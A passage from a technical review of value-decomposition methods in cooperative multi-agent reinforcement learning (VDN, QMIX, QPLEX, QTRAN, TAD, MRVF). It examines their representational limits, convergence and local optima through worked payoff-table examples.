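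*Weighted QMIX* (2020) defines monotonicity as ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0. This guarantees that Q_tot is at its maximum when every agent picks one of its best actions, but other joint actions may also maximise it. For example, if Q_tot is constant, every joint action is a maximiser, even if the agents have strict preferences. If the inequality is strict, an agent that switches from one of its best actions to a worse one lowers Q_tot, so the only maximisers are the joint actions in which every agent picks one of its best actions.

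QTRAN learns an unrestricted Q_tot alongside the individual functions. Let ā be the joint action that the agents choose by maximising their own values. The method aims for

Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ) + V − Q_tot(a) = 0 at a = ā, and ≥ 0 elsewhere,

where V depends on the state but not on the action. If this holds, ā maximises Q_tot, because no other joint action has a larger sum and Q_tot never exceeds the sum plus V. In practice, QTRAN adds squared violations to the training loss, so it satisfies IGM only approximately.

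*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that QTRAN's proofs show that the method satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every function for which IGM is possible. But a supplementary proof by Son and colleagues covers any finite table with a unique best joint action, because multiplying suitable individual functions by a small enough constant makes QTRAN's inequality hold. With ties, the inequality can be stricter than inclusion. In the XOR game, it holds only if both agents are indifferent between their actions, which leaves them without a way to coordinate.

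Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, enforce IGM exactly. Let V_i be agent i's highest individual value, and let A_i = Q_i − V_i, which is zero for its best actions and negative for the rest. QPLEX computes

Q_tot(s, a) = Σ V_i(s) + Σ λ_i(s, a) A_i(s, a_i), with every λ_i > 0.

The second sum is zero exactly when every agent plays one of its best actions. Because the weights λ_i depend on the whole joint action, they can give every other joint action any value below the maximum. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that QPLEX can represent every IGM function, provided its networks can approximate any function.

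QPLEX can't represent the XOR game exactly, but it can come arbitrarily close by making the weights for the second of the two best joint actions very small. This agrees with an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the agents mostly took their currently preferred actions. QPLEX's error kept falling but never reached zero, while the errors of VDN and QMIX grew. All three methods still learned a value near 1 for one of the two best joint actions.

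To break a tie, the agents must differ. If two agents in the XOR game share a network and receive the same input, they choose the same action and earn 0. In a longer game by Fu and colleagues, two agents cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one must wait. QMIX averaged a reward of −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, while policy-gradient methods with agent-specific policies reached the optimum of −0.48. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower rewards to the limited set of functions that value decomposition can represent. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because individual functions that always make the same agent wait would satisfy the inclusion version. If the agents shared a network, the game's symmetric observations could also explain the failure.

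Another option is to stop choosing each agent's action separately. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) represents Q_tot with functions of pairs of agents, which can express values that no monotonic mix can. The team must then maximise Q_tot jointly, using dynamic programming.

### A game in which the best action looks bad on average

Son and colleagues compare the methods on a one-step game with two agents and three actions each.

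| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action, (A, A), is unique, so suitable individual functions exist. But neither a sum nor a monotonic function can represent the table, because A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C.

If the data cover all nine joint actions equally, the least-squares additive fit to each entry is its row mean plus its column mean minus the grand mean. The first row and first column each have a mean of −5.33, the others each have a mean of −4, and the grand mean is −4.44. The fit is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 at (A, A) and −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56 at (B, B). Each agent prefers B or C to A, so the team earns 0 instead of 8.

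The problem gets worse with more actions. If each agent has k actions and the payoffs follow the same pattern, the additive fit favours A only if the best payoff exceeds 12(k − 2). This threshold is 12 with three actions and 96 with ten. It also depends on how often each action appears in the data. In the three-action game with a best payoff of 8, the additive fit favours A if each agent independently plays A more than 37.5% of the time.

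Son et al. and Wang et al. both found that QMIX, trained on uniform data, learned a value of about −8 for (A, A) and the same value for joint actions in which one agent plays A. However, this isn't the best monotonic fit.

| Joint actions | True payoff | Additive fit | QMIX as trained | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.22 | about −8 | 8 |
| One plays A | −12 | −4.89 | about −8 | −6 |
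| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | about 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | 0 | 455 | about 320 | 288 |

The best monotonic fit ranks A first for both agents and would give the team a payoff of 8. So although QMIX's function class can't represent the payoffs exactly, QMIX fails in this game because gradient training stopped at a worse solution. VDN fails because even its best fit chooses the wrong action.

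These failures are common in small games. Son and colleagues also tested 310 three-by-three games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. QTRAN found the best joint action in all of them, while VDN and QMIX both did worse in 177. They also used a grid game in which the team gets a reward of 1 if at least two predators catch a prey together but is penalized if one catches it alone. Under the two higher penalties, teams of four predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

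A larger function class is not enough for good results in harder tasks. QTRAN performed worst of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared on 17 combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. They suggest this may be because QTRAN enforces IGM only approximately.

### A correct choice from a wrong table

If the payoff at (A, A) is 12 instead of 8, every row and column mean is −4. With uniform data, the additive fit is then −4 everywhere, so the agents have no reason to prefer any action. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on this version, using data in which agents mostly took their currently preferred actions.

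| Joint actions | True payoff | Learned by QMIX | Learned by QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 12 | −12.0 | 12.0 |
| One plays A | −12 | −12.0 | −14.6 to −17.8 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | about 0 | −44.0 to −44.9 |

A low average error doesn't mean the agents choose well. QMIX's table is nearly correct for eight of the nine joint actions, but its error at (A, A) makes the team choose B or C and earn 0. QPLEX's table is off by about 44 for four joint actions, yet the team chooses (A, A) and earns 12.

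Hu and colleagues attribute the errors of both methods to monotonic constraints. That can't be the full explanation for QPLEX, because QPLEX can represent the true payoff table. Wang and colleagues trained QPLEX on uniform data from the version with a payoff of 8, and it learned every entry to within about 0.2. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agents would have rarely played B or C together once both favoured A, so there was little data to correct those entries.

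QPLEX's wrong entries don't affect one-step targets, which use only the maximum of Q_tot, but they matter if the team can't take its preferred action. Suppose agent 1 breaks down and can only play B. Agent 2 should then play B or C for a payoff of 0, but QPLEX's table gives A the highest value, and playing A yields a payoff of −12.

Conversely, a perfect fit to the payoff table doesn't guarantee good choices if the mixing function is unrestricted. Such a function can decrease as an agent's value rises, so that the agent's preferred action lowers Q_tot. Hu and colleagues prove that individual functions can fit a payoff table with zero error and still violate IGM. Whether training avoids such functions depends on the training dynamics.

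### Testing a trained team

VDN, QMIX and QPLEX satisfy IGM with respect to their own learned Q_tot by construction, so the agents' choices will always pass a check against that function. The test has to use true returns instead, for instance by starting a simulator in a chosen state, trying a different joint action and then following the team's policy.

Changing one agent's action at a time can miss a better joint choice. In the three-by-three game, a team at (B, B) sees its return fall from 0 to −12 if one agent switches to A, and gains only if both switch. Ten agents with five actions each have 40 single changes in a given state and 720 changes to exactly two agents' actions. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, estimating each average with a standard error of 0.5 takes 400 runs, or 288,000 runs for all the pairs. Some changes will look better by chance, so the most promising ones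 need fresh runs. Finding a change that improves the return proves that the team's choice isn't optimal in that state, but finding none doesn't prove that it is optimal, because an improvement may require three or more agents to switch together.

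## Checking that repeated fitting converges

IGM is a condition on a single value function, but Q-learning produces a sequence of them, each fitted to targets computed from the previous one. In a longer task, unlike in a one-step game, a fitting error enters the next round's targets, where it can grow.

Wang and colleagues study this process as fitted Q-iteration with a factorised function class. In each round, the learner fits Q_tot to the targets y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′), and each agent's new policy takes the action that maximises its new individual function Q_i. The team reward directly trains only Q_tot, and each Q_i gets its values from how the function class relates it to Q_tot.

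### The additive update as credit assignment

Suppose the class consists of sums of individual values, every agent can tell the state from its observation, and the data come from agents that acted independently and gave every action a positive probability. When the agents observe the state itself, the best fit is

Q_i(s, a_i) = E[y | s, a_i] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y | s] + w_i(s),

where the averages run over the data. The terms w_i are arbitrary numbers that add up to zero, so they affect neither Q_tot nor anyone's choice. For two agents, Q_tot is again the row mean plus the column mean minus the grand mean.

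Wang and colleagues read the formula as a form of credit assignment. An agent's credit is what the team earns on average when that agent takes a_i, minus part of what the team earns on average overall. Counterfactual difference rewards, an older method, subtract the whole overall average. If a team of five agents earns 10 whatever they do, difference rewards give each agent 0, while the additive fit gives each agent 2, which adds up to the correct total. Leaving out this constant doesn't matter for a policy-gradient method, but it does for Q-learning, because the total is used to compute the next round's targets.

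The credit also depends on teammates' actions in the data, which may differ from their actions in the best joint action. This is why the additive fit did not select the best action in the three-by-three game.

### A game in which the values grow without limit

With two agents, two actions each and uniform data, the formula gives a simple rule for one corner of the table. If a is the target there, b and c are the targets next to it, and d is the target in the opposite corner, the fitted value is

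(a + b)/2 + (a + c)/2 − (a + b + c + d)/4 = (3a + b + c − d)/4.

Suppose three joint actions keep the team in a state valued at V, and the fourth ends the task with no reward. Three targets then include γV and the fourth doesn't, so the fitted value of the joint action in which both agents choose differently from the fourth includes 5γV/4. For γ above 4/5, this is more than V, and the value grows every round.

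Wang and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove divergence. In state s₂, the team earns 1 if both agents play action 1. It leaves s₂ only if both play action 2, and then it stays in s₁ forever and earns nothing. If the value of s₁ starts at zero, the targets in s₂ are as follows.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 1 + γV | γV |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | γV | 0 |

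The fitted value when both agents play 1 is 3/4 + 5γV/4, which matches the recursion in the proof once the two agents' shares are added. At γ = 0.9 the true value is 10. Starting from zero, the fitted value passes 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 2,160 after 50 rounds and 780,000 after 100.

The value also grows from a negative start. The recursion for both agents playing 1 would stay at V = −6, but there the fit assigns −1.6 to both playing 2, and the next target uses the larger number. The value then goes from −1.6 to −0.61 to 0.06 and keeps growing. The game therefore has no fixed point under uniform data. If s₁ starts at some other value, that value decays to zero and the growth follows.

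These runaway values still rank the actions in s₂ correctly, so testing the policy there would not reveal the problem. But they can cause a wrong choice in an earlier state. Suppose one agent must choose between a single reward of 50 and moving to s₂, which is worth 9 after discounting. After about 20 rounds, the fitted value of moving exceeds 50, so the agent moves to s₂ and the team receives 9 instead of 50.

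### Why the update is no longer a contraction

In the corner formula, the absolute values of the four weights add up to 1.5, so changing every target by at most 1 can change the fit by as much as 1.5. A full round therefore multiplies the largest gap between two value functions by up to 1.5γ, which is below 1 only if γ is below 2/3. This factor grows with the number of agents. For ten agents with five actions each and uniform data, it is about 5.1γ, so this argument guarantees convergence only for γ below about 0.2.

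Repeated fitting can still converge without the contraction. In the two-state game, the values converge to the wrong number for γ between 2/3 and 4/5. At γ = 0.75, they settle at 12 instead of 4.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) argues for convergence by assuming that the optimal Q_tot is itself a sum and that projecting onto the additive class never widens the largest gap between two value functions. The second assumption is the demanding one. A least-squares fit to independent, exploratory data violates it whenever two or more agents have a choice, because the fitted value of a joint action gives negative weight to joint actions in which all of those agents choose differently.

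A small change to the two-state game shows that repeated fitting can fail to converge to the optimum even when the optimum is additive. Suppose the agents together earn 8 when both play action 2, and keep γ = 0.9. The optimal values in s₂ are then 10, 9, 9 and 8, which can be written exactly as a sum of one term per agent. But near the optimum, each round of fitting multiplies the error by 1.125. The value grows without limit if it starts at 10.1, and if it starts at zero it settles at 7.4, where both agents prefer action 2 and the team earns 8 instead of 10. Smaller update steps would slow the drift away from 10 but not reverse it.

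### Data close to the current policy

The weights in the fit depend on the data, so collecting different data can restore stability. Suppose each agent in the original two-state game plays action 1 except with probability q. The update becomes

V ← (1 − q²) + γ(1 + q²)V,

which converges if q² is below (1 − γ)/γ. Under ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent takes a random action with probability ε, q is ε/2 here. The values therefore converge for ε below 0.67 at γ = 0.9, and below 0.2 at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, they settle at 10.2, close to the true 10. Wang and colleagues also found stable training in this game at ε = 0.1 and 0.01.

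Their general theorem covers a version of the algorithm that collects new data in every round with the current ε-greedy policy. If the optimal policy is unique, the data are unlimited and ε is small enough, there is a region around the optimal values that the update maps into itself. Every function in the region selects the optimal actions, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the region contains a fixed point of the update.

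The result is local, so it doesn't guarantee that training ever enters the region. The modified game with ε = 0.1 has another fixed point near 8, at which both agents play action 2. The data there contain so few cases of both agents playing action 1 that the fit undervalues that joint action, and the team keeps earning 8.

The value of ε that the proof shows to be sufficient is also far too small to use. It depends on the gap in value between the best joint action and the others. The paper defines this as the largest such gap, but the proof needs the smallest. With a gap of 1, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the proof requires ε below about 0.00001 for two agents with two actions each, and below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ten agents with five actions each. The two-state calculation shows that much more exploration can be safe, but it applies only to that game.

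Correlated exploration changes the weights too. If a fraction η of the data comes from agents that always choose the same action, and the rest comes from uniformly random actions, the growth factor in the two-state game is γ(5 − η)/4. At γ = 0.99, the values diverge for every η below 0.96. Wang and colleagues found that VDN and QMIX networks trained on such mixtures diverged, except at η = 1, where the two agents always choose the same action.

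### Why the full IGM class converges

Repeated fitting converges on the same game if the learner can use every function that satisfies IGM. For any table of targets, one can set Q_tot equal to the table and give the agents the same 1-or-0 values as before, based on the table's best joint action. The class therefore contains every possible target, so the regression error is zero and each round is an ordinary Bellman update, which contracts by the same factor γ as for a single decision-maker. In the two-state game, the fitted values are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, converging to 10.

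Wang and colleagues state IGM as an equality, but when several joint actions tie for best, they pick one in their proof by a fixed ordering, which satisfies only the inclusion version. Under the equality version, the class can approach the targets of the XOR game but doesn't contain them, so no best fit exists. The theorem therefore holds if one reads IGM as inclusion.

Each of the theorem's three assumptions supports a particular step of the proof:

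- **Exact minimisation.** The regression has to find the zero-error function. Ye and colleagues prove that gradient descent can stop elsewhere.
- **Data on every joint action.** A joint action that never occurs has no target, so the fit can assign it any value. If that value is the highest in its state, it enters the next round's targets.
- **Observations that reveal the state to every agent.** If only one agent sees a signal that both must match, as in the earlier example, the class no longer contains every target. A fixed window of recent observations is enough if it identifies the state.

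The theorem holds even when the agents in the data don't act independently, and in the experiments with correlated data, the value of η made no difference to QPLEX or QTRAN. But a class that can match any table of targets has as many free values as the joint table, so factorisation saves computation here but doesn't reduce the amount of data the theorem requires.

The guarantee applies to the function class rather than to one architecture. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formulation of the full class and uses it to extend earlier models with a thin extra layer.

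Whether QMIX converges can depend on its activation function. In the two-state game, action 1 is better whatever the teammate does, so a monotonic function can match the targets exactly. Wang and colleagues found that QMIX still diverged. They traced the divergence to its activation function, ELU, which is linear for positive inputs, and stopped it by replacing ELU with tanh.

The slope of ELU never decreases as its input rises. A network of ELU units with non-negative weights therefore can't represent diminishing returns, where an agent's better action adds less if its teammate has also chosen well. The targets have this shape once γV exceeds 1, because the first agent to play action 1 adds γV and the second adds only 1. The closest function the network can represent is then the additive fit, and the values grow at the same rate as VDN's. Coverage rewards, such as those for drones photographing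 the same site, also have diminishing returns.

### Fixed datasets from StarCraft II

Wang and colleagues used nine StarCraft II combat maps to test whether the difference between additive and IGM classes matters for deep networks. They trained VDN online on each map and kept its entire history of 20,000 to 50,000 episodes. By the end of training, VDN won 61.7% to 99.6% of its battles, depending on the map. Wang and colleagues then trained new VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX teams on the stored episodes alone, with three datasets per map and two runs on each. To match the theorem's assumption about observations, they gave every agent the full game state along with its usual view.

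QPLEX and QTRAN performed best, while VDN did poorly on data that another VDN team had produced while learning to win. Differences in parameter count do not explain the gap, because enlarging VDN to about the size of QPLEX helped on some easy maps but made no fundamental difference on harder ones, and enlarging QMIX had little effect.

These results agree with the theory's prediction that an additive class is sensitive to its data, but they don't test the convergence theorem. On the map with ten soldiers against eleven, the soldiers can choose their targets in about 26 billion ways, but the dataset contains at most five million time steps, so most joint actions never appear in it. QPLEX and QTRAN must therefore have relied on their networks to generalise. VDN's poor results could come from wrong values for rarely tried actions, a common problem when learning from fixed data, rather than from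 the runaway growth in the two-state game.

### Neural networks and decomposable games

The other way to remove the fitting error is to restrict the game instead of enlarging the class. Dou and colleagues study VDN in decomposable games, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are sums with one term per agent:

R(s, a) = Σ R_i(s_i, a_i) and P(s′ | s, a) = Σ F_i(s′ | s_i, a_i).

Dou and colleagues prove that a game is decomposable exactly when the Bellman update turns every function Q, additive or not, into an additive one. Fitted Q-iteration only needs the update to keep additive functions additive, because its current function is already additive. Two robots that move independently and earn separate rewards are not a decomposable game, since their joint transition probabilities are products rather than sums of individual terms, yet VDN has no fitting error for them either.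 The claim by Dou and colleagues that these algorithms implicitly assume a decomposable game is therefore too strong.

Their assumptions differ from those of Wang and colleagues in most other respects. States are continuous, and the data are a finite number of independent samples from a fixed distribution. Each agent sees only its own part of the state, which is enough because the rest doesn't affect its term in the sum. The fit no longer has to be perfect, but the targets must be sums of functions smooth enough for the agents' networks to approximate.

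After K rounds, the average loss compared with the optimal values is at most

2φγε_max/(1 − γ)² + 4γ^(K+1)R_max/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_max is the largest root-mean-square fitting error in any round, R_max is the largest reward, and φ measures how much the states and actions that policies can reach differ from those in the data. At γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, 78 rounds bring the second term below 0.1. The first term is 180φε_max, and more rounds don't reduce it.

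Dou and colleagues derive convergence rates for deep networks by bounding this fitting error. The additive structure helps because it limits the complexity of the function class, measured by the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the class to a given accuracy. For n agents and accuracy δ, this logarithm is at most n times its value for one agent at accuracy δ/n, so for typical networks it grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

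The amount of data required can still grow exponentially with the number of agents, because φ can. If ten agents with five actions each explore uniformly, φ as Dou and colleagues define it is at least 9.8 million, the number of joint actions. A bound of 0.1 would then require a fitting error below 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is useful only if the data are already weighted toward the joint actions that good policies take.

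Dou and colleagues state that fitted Q-iteration can still converge to the optimum in games that are not decomposable when the learner projects the Q-function into the additive class in every round. This can't be true for every game and dataset, because the same procedure diverges in the two-state game. Their networks have bounded outputs, which rules out infinite values but not large errors. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 50 available elsewhere in the task, the bound on the team value is 500, and uniform data would drive the value of s₂ up to that bound instead of 10.

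## Checking that gradient training reaches the solution the theorem names

The convergence theorem for the full IGM class assumes that every regression finds the best function in the class, but gradient training can stop at a local optimum. Ye and colleagues prove that this can happen whether a team trains decentralised policies directly or trains a factorised value function, even when the class contains every table of values.

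### Policies that no small step improves

In their game with 10, 5 and 1 on the diagonal and −30 elsewhere, suppose both agents play the second action, for a reward of 5, and each then shifts a probability ε to the first. The expected reward becomes

5 − 70ε + 75ε².

The loss is proportional to ε because a single agent's deviation can cause it, while the gain is proportional to ε² because both agents must deviate at once. The reward falls until ε reaches 7/15 and exceeds 5 only when ε is above 14/15, so gradient steps lead back to the second action.

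Which way an undecided agent moves depends on the same fraction. If its partner plays the first action with probability q and otherwise the second, the agent averages 40q − 30 from the first action and 5 − 35q from the second. It therefore prefers the first action only if q is above 7/15, or about 47%, even though that action is part of the best outcome.

With all three actions available, the result depends on the starting policy. Suppose both agents start from the same policy, drawn uniformly at random, and train with the natural policy gradient, a standard variant that repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its expected reward. The team then converges to a reward of 10 from 39% of starting policies, to 5 from 33% and to 1 from 28%. Restarting training a few times would solve this game, but if a task contained ten separate choices of this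 kind, only about one run in 13,000 would get all ten right.

A larger reward for the best outcome helps much less in a big team. Suppose the team earns 1,000 if everyone plays the first action, 5 if everyone plays the second, and −30 otherwise. With two agents, each prefers the first action once its partner plays it with probability above 3%. With ten agents, each prefers it only once each of its nine teammates plays it with probability above 41%.

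Ye and colleagues' theorem covers any smooth parameterisation that can represent every decentralised policy. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose one of k actions and receive a payoff of i if both choose action i, and 0 if their actions differ. The game has k − 1 inferior local optima, each surrounded by a region of parameters that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate never escapes. Ye and colleagues also note that a five-by-five game with random payoffs has about 2.8 equilibria on average. The same calculation gives about 238,000 for ten agents with five actions each, because a joint action only has to beat the 40 alternatives in which one agent switches to be an equilibrium.

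Even with full observation, gradient training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give a single-state example in which two agents earn 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. If both agents start out playing a with probability below 1/3, gradient ascent leads them both to play b. Policy gradient would reach the optimum if a central controller chose the joint action.

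Zhang and colleagues restore global convergence by adding a strong enough entropy bonus, a reward for keeping each agent's policy random. The guarantee then applies to the reward plus the bonus, and the resulting policies can earn far less than the maximum reward. In their example, a bonus weight of 0.33 is enough to leave a single stationary point, where the team earns 1.99 of a possible 2. In the 10/5/1 game restricted to its first two actions, the weight has to exceed about 14.8. At 15, the team earns 2.4 at the only stationary point, less than at the inferior equilibrium. Slowly reducing the bonus from there would raise the team's reward to 10, but the theorem assumes a fixed weight.

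### How a complete value class gets stuck

Value decomposition has a different kind of local optimum because it minimises the error in Q_tot rather than maximising the reward. Suppose that in the 10/5/1 game, each agent's value function gives its second action a strictly higher value than any other. A small change to the parameters doesn't alter this ranking, so by IGM the joint action worth 5 must keep the highest Q_tot. With uniform data, the best fit under this restriction assigns 7.5 to the joint actions worth 5 and 10 and is exact everywhere else, giving a total squared error of 12.5. A perfect fit exists, but the parameters can reach it only by passing through worse fits or by changing the agents' rankings.

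Ye and colleagues construct such a local minimum for every joint action, including those that are not equilibria. If the agents' rankings select one of the outcomes worth −30, the best fit assigns −3.5 to it and to all three diagonal outcomes. The theorem is weaker than the one for policy gradients in one respect, because it shows that training gets stuck if it starts at one of these minima but doesn't show the same for a region around them. How often training gets stuck from nearby points depends on the architecture.

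QPLEX shows how gradient training can miss the solution the theorem names. It computes Q_tot by adding weighted shortfalls λA to its highest value V. If Q_tot is too low for some joint action, gradient descent can raise it by reducing the weight λ or the size of A. The agent stops ranking that action below its current choice if A reaches zero first, but if λ does, the gradient on A vanishes and the ranking stays as it was. For a single such entry, with V fixed and λ and A as free parameters, small gradient steps reduce λ² and A² by equal amounts, so whichever starts smaller in magnitude reaches zero first.

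Ye and colleagues observed this failure in a two-by-two game with payoffs of −20 and 10 in the first row and 10 and 9 in the second. QPLEX started at the joint action worth 9, and its values hovered around −20 for the first entry and 29/3, the average of the other three payoffs, for the rest. The starting joint action isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could have raised the reward to 10 by switching alone. Policy gradient would leave it, provided the two agents' policies were not identical.

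### Choosing in sequence and then distilling

Ye and colleagues' remedy, the Transformation And Distillation framework (TAD), turns the team into a single decision-maker during training. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each sees the state and the choices already made. Each partial list of choices counts as a new state, and the reward arrives after the last choice. The discount factor per choice is γ^(1/n), so the choices of all n agents together are discounted by the original factor γ. Every policy's value in the new problem is the same constant multiple of its value in the original one, so the best policies in the two problems correspond.

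In the 10/5/1 game, the second agent now learns a separate reply to each of the first agent's actions. Once it has learned the best replies, the first agent chooses between payoffs of 10, 5 and 1. Exploration is still necessary because the second agent can learn the best reply to the first agent's first action only if the first agent sometimes plays it, and that action earns −16.7 on average while the replies are random.

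In the second stage, distillation, each agent gets a policy it can follow alone. If every agent sees the full state, these policies can exactly reproduce the sequential policy once it is made deterministic by always taking its most probable action. The third agent, for example, can then work out from the state what the first two will do and choose accordingly. Ye and colleagues prove that TAD finds the team optimum in every fully observed task if the single-agent algorithm it uses is guaranteed to find the optimum.

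For ten agents with five actions each, the transformation replaces 9.8 million joint actions in every state with about 12.2 million combinations of partial list and next action. It also lengthens the horizon. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor per choice is about 0.99, so the effective horizon rises from 10 to 95 choices. Ye and colleagues point out that the best possible algorithm needs no more samples than before, but a particular algorithm might. The bound they cite for Q-learning grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so here it increases by a factor of about 8,300.

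With partial observation, distillation can lose information. In the earlier example, both agents must match a signal that only the first one sees. During training, the second agent can infer the signal from the first agent's action. During execution, it sees neither the signal nor that action, so the team's success rate falls from 100% to 50%. For such tasks, Ye and colleagues train the separate policies to imitate the sequential one as closely as possible, but without a guarantee.

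Ye and colleagues tested TAD with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, on ten one-step games with five actions per agent. It found the optimum in all ten games. None of the six other methods, including QPLEX and MAPPO, did so. TAD also outperformed MAPPO on four of six StarCraft II maps. The distilled policies performed about as well as the sequential ones, even though the agents had only partial observations, so the loss in the signal example isn't typical of these maps. On one map they designed, an enemy unit that explodes can be stopped only if all three agents attack it, while a weaker enemy stands closer. Agents trained with MAPPO kept attacking the closer enemy, while those trained with TAD switched to the exploding one after four million training steps.

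### Greedy choices that keep themselves in place

In value decomposition, the training loss depends on the agents' current greedy action, which determines which joint actions exploration records most often and, in some methods, also sets the weights in the loss. The gradient therefore jumps when the greedy action changes. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training as a sequence of such jumps. They fix the current greedy action, find the functions that minimise the resulting loss, and repeat with the greedy joint action under those functions.

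A joint action is a stable point if this process, starting from that action, selects it again. It is strongly stable if every minimiser of the loss selects it, and weakly stable if only some do. Training converges reliably to the team optimum only if the optimum is strongly stable and every other joint action is unstable.

A predator-prey task shows how a poor choice can be stable. Two predators that attack the same prey together earn 10, while one that attacks alone gets a penalty of 2. Each predator picks one of its six actions at random 5% of the time. If neither would otherwise attack, this exploration produces a joint attack about once in 14,400 steps and solo attacks more than a hundred times as often. The best monotonic fit therefore assigns about −2 to attacking, whatever the teammate does, so the predators still don't attack. In the full task with eight predators, Tao and colleagues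 found that QMIX learned to catch prey at this penalty if exploration declined over a million steps instead of 50,000, but still failed with a penalty of 5.

Weighted QMIX is meant to correct such errors by giving a weight of 1 to the current joint action and any better ones, and a weight α below 1 to the rest. Tao and colleagues give a game in which the optimum is still unstable for every α. A smaller game shows how this can happen.

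| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 3 |

A monotonic function must rank agent 2's actions the same way in both rows. Suppose the data are uniform and the team is at the optimum, (A, A). If the function ranks A first, its best fit assigns 1.5 to both entries in the second row, for a weighted squared error of 4.5α. If it ranks B first, its best fit assigns a single value between 3 and 4 to both entries in the first row, for an error of α/(1 + α). The second error is always smaller, so the team moves to (A, B) and earns 3.

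From there, the entries worth 4 and 3 in the first row both have full weight, and ranking B first has an error of 0.5. If α is above 1/9, the team stays at the entry worth 3. If α is lower, ranking A first is better again, so the team returns to (A, A) and then leaves again. At α = 0.1, which Tao and colleagues use in their experiments, this game has no stable point.

ResQ (2022) has the opposite problem. It can fit every table exactly because it adds a correction that can lower Q_tot for any joint action except the current choice. Tao and colleagues prove that only optimal joint actions are stable, but that their stability is weak. They illustrate this with the following game.

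| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

When the team chooses (A, A), the monotonic part of ResQ can assign 8 to every joint action, or 9 to (B, C) and 8 to the rest. In both cases, the correction lowers every value except that of (A, A) to its true payoff, so the loss is zero. But in the second case, the agents switch to (B, C) and earn 0. Because both solutions have the same loss, noise in training can move the team away from an optimum it has already found.

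QPLEX fails the other requirement. Its optimum is stable, but for the reason described above, so are other joint actions. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points, while QMIX finds the optimum easily. A larger function class can therefore make training less reliable, even though it contains better solutions.

### Fitting in several rounds

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), can take several fits to find the optimum. It learns an unrestricted estimate of Q_tot and fits a monotonic function to it, which gives a first joint action. In each later round, the target for a joint action is its estimated gain over the previous choice, or zero if there is no gain.

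In the three-by-three game above, the best monotonic fit to uniform data selects (C, C), worth 5. Its mean squared error is 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best fit that ranks A first for both agents. In the second round, the target is 3 for (A, A) and 0 for every other joint action. A monotonic function can match this exactly, so the agents choose (A, A). In the third round, every target is 0, so the procedure finds no further gain and stops.

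Two results support the method. First, it reaches the optimum in a finite number of rounds if each round until then strictly improves on the last. Second, when QMIX is fitted perfectly to data made up mostly of the current choice, with a small enough share of random joint actions, a joint action with the lowest target is never stable. Every joint action that offers no gain has the lowest target, zero, so a round can't settle on one.

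But the team may never settle on a joint action. In the XOR game, which rewards two agents for choosing different actions, suppose the team starts at (1, 1). The best monotonic fit assigns 0 to (1, 1) and 2/3 to the other three joint actions, so both agents prefer action 2 and move to (2, 2). By symmetry, the next fit sends them back. Both joint actions are unstable, as the theorem requires, yet the team alternates between them and earns nothing. Small steps and stored data from earlier choices may break this cycle in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that each round improves.

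Tao and colleagues tested MRVF with three rounds on generated games in which the reward is positive only if all agents pick matching actions. With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions have positive rewards, and MRVF always found the best one. With five agents, it usually found the best joint action, while the other methods rarely earned a positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions have positive rewards, and MRVF also often missed the optimum, but it still did better than the other methods.

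In the predator-prey task with a penalty of 5, MRVF learned to catch prey, while the methods it was designed to improve on earned about zero because their agents avoided attacking. The share of decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% without a penalty to nearly 50% with the highest penalty. In StarCraft II, that share was about 20%, and MRVF had only a small advantage over a version with one round. MRVF had the best win rate, or was within 0.05 of it, in six scenarios, compared with three for QMIX and one for QPLEX.

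These comparisons favour MRVF in one respect, because its agents exchange information while acting and QMIX agents don't. Before each new round, every MRVF agent needs to know the whole team's previous choice, and someone has to evaluate the joint estimate to decide when to stop. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of communication over several rounds. A team that can't communicate during execution therefore can't use MRVF as it stands.

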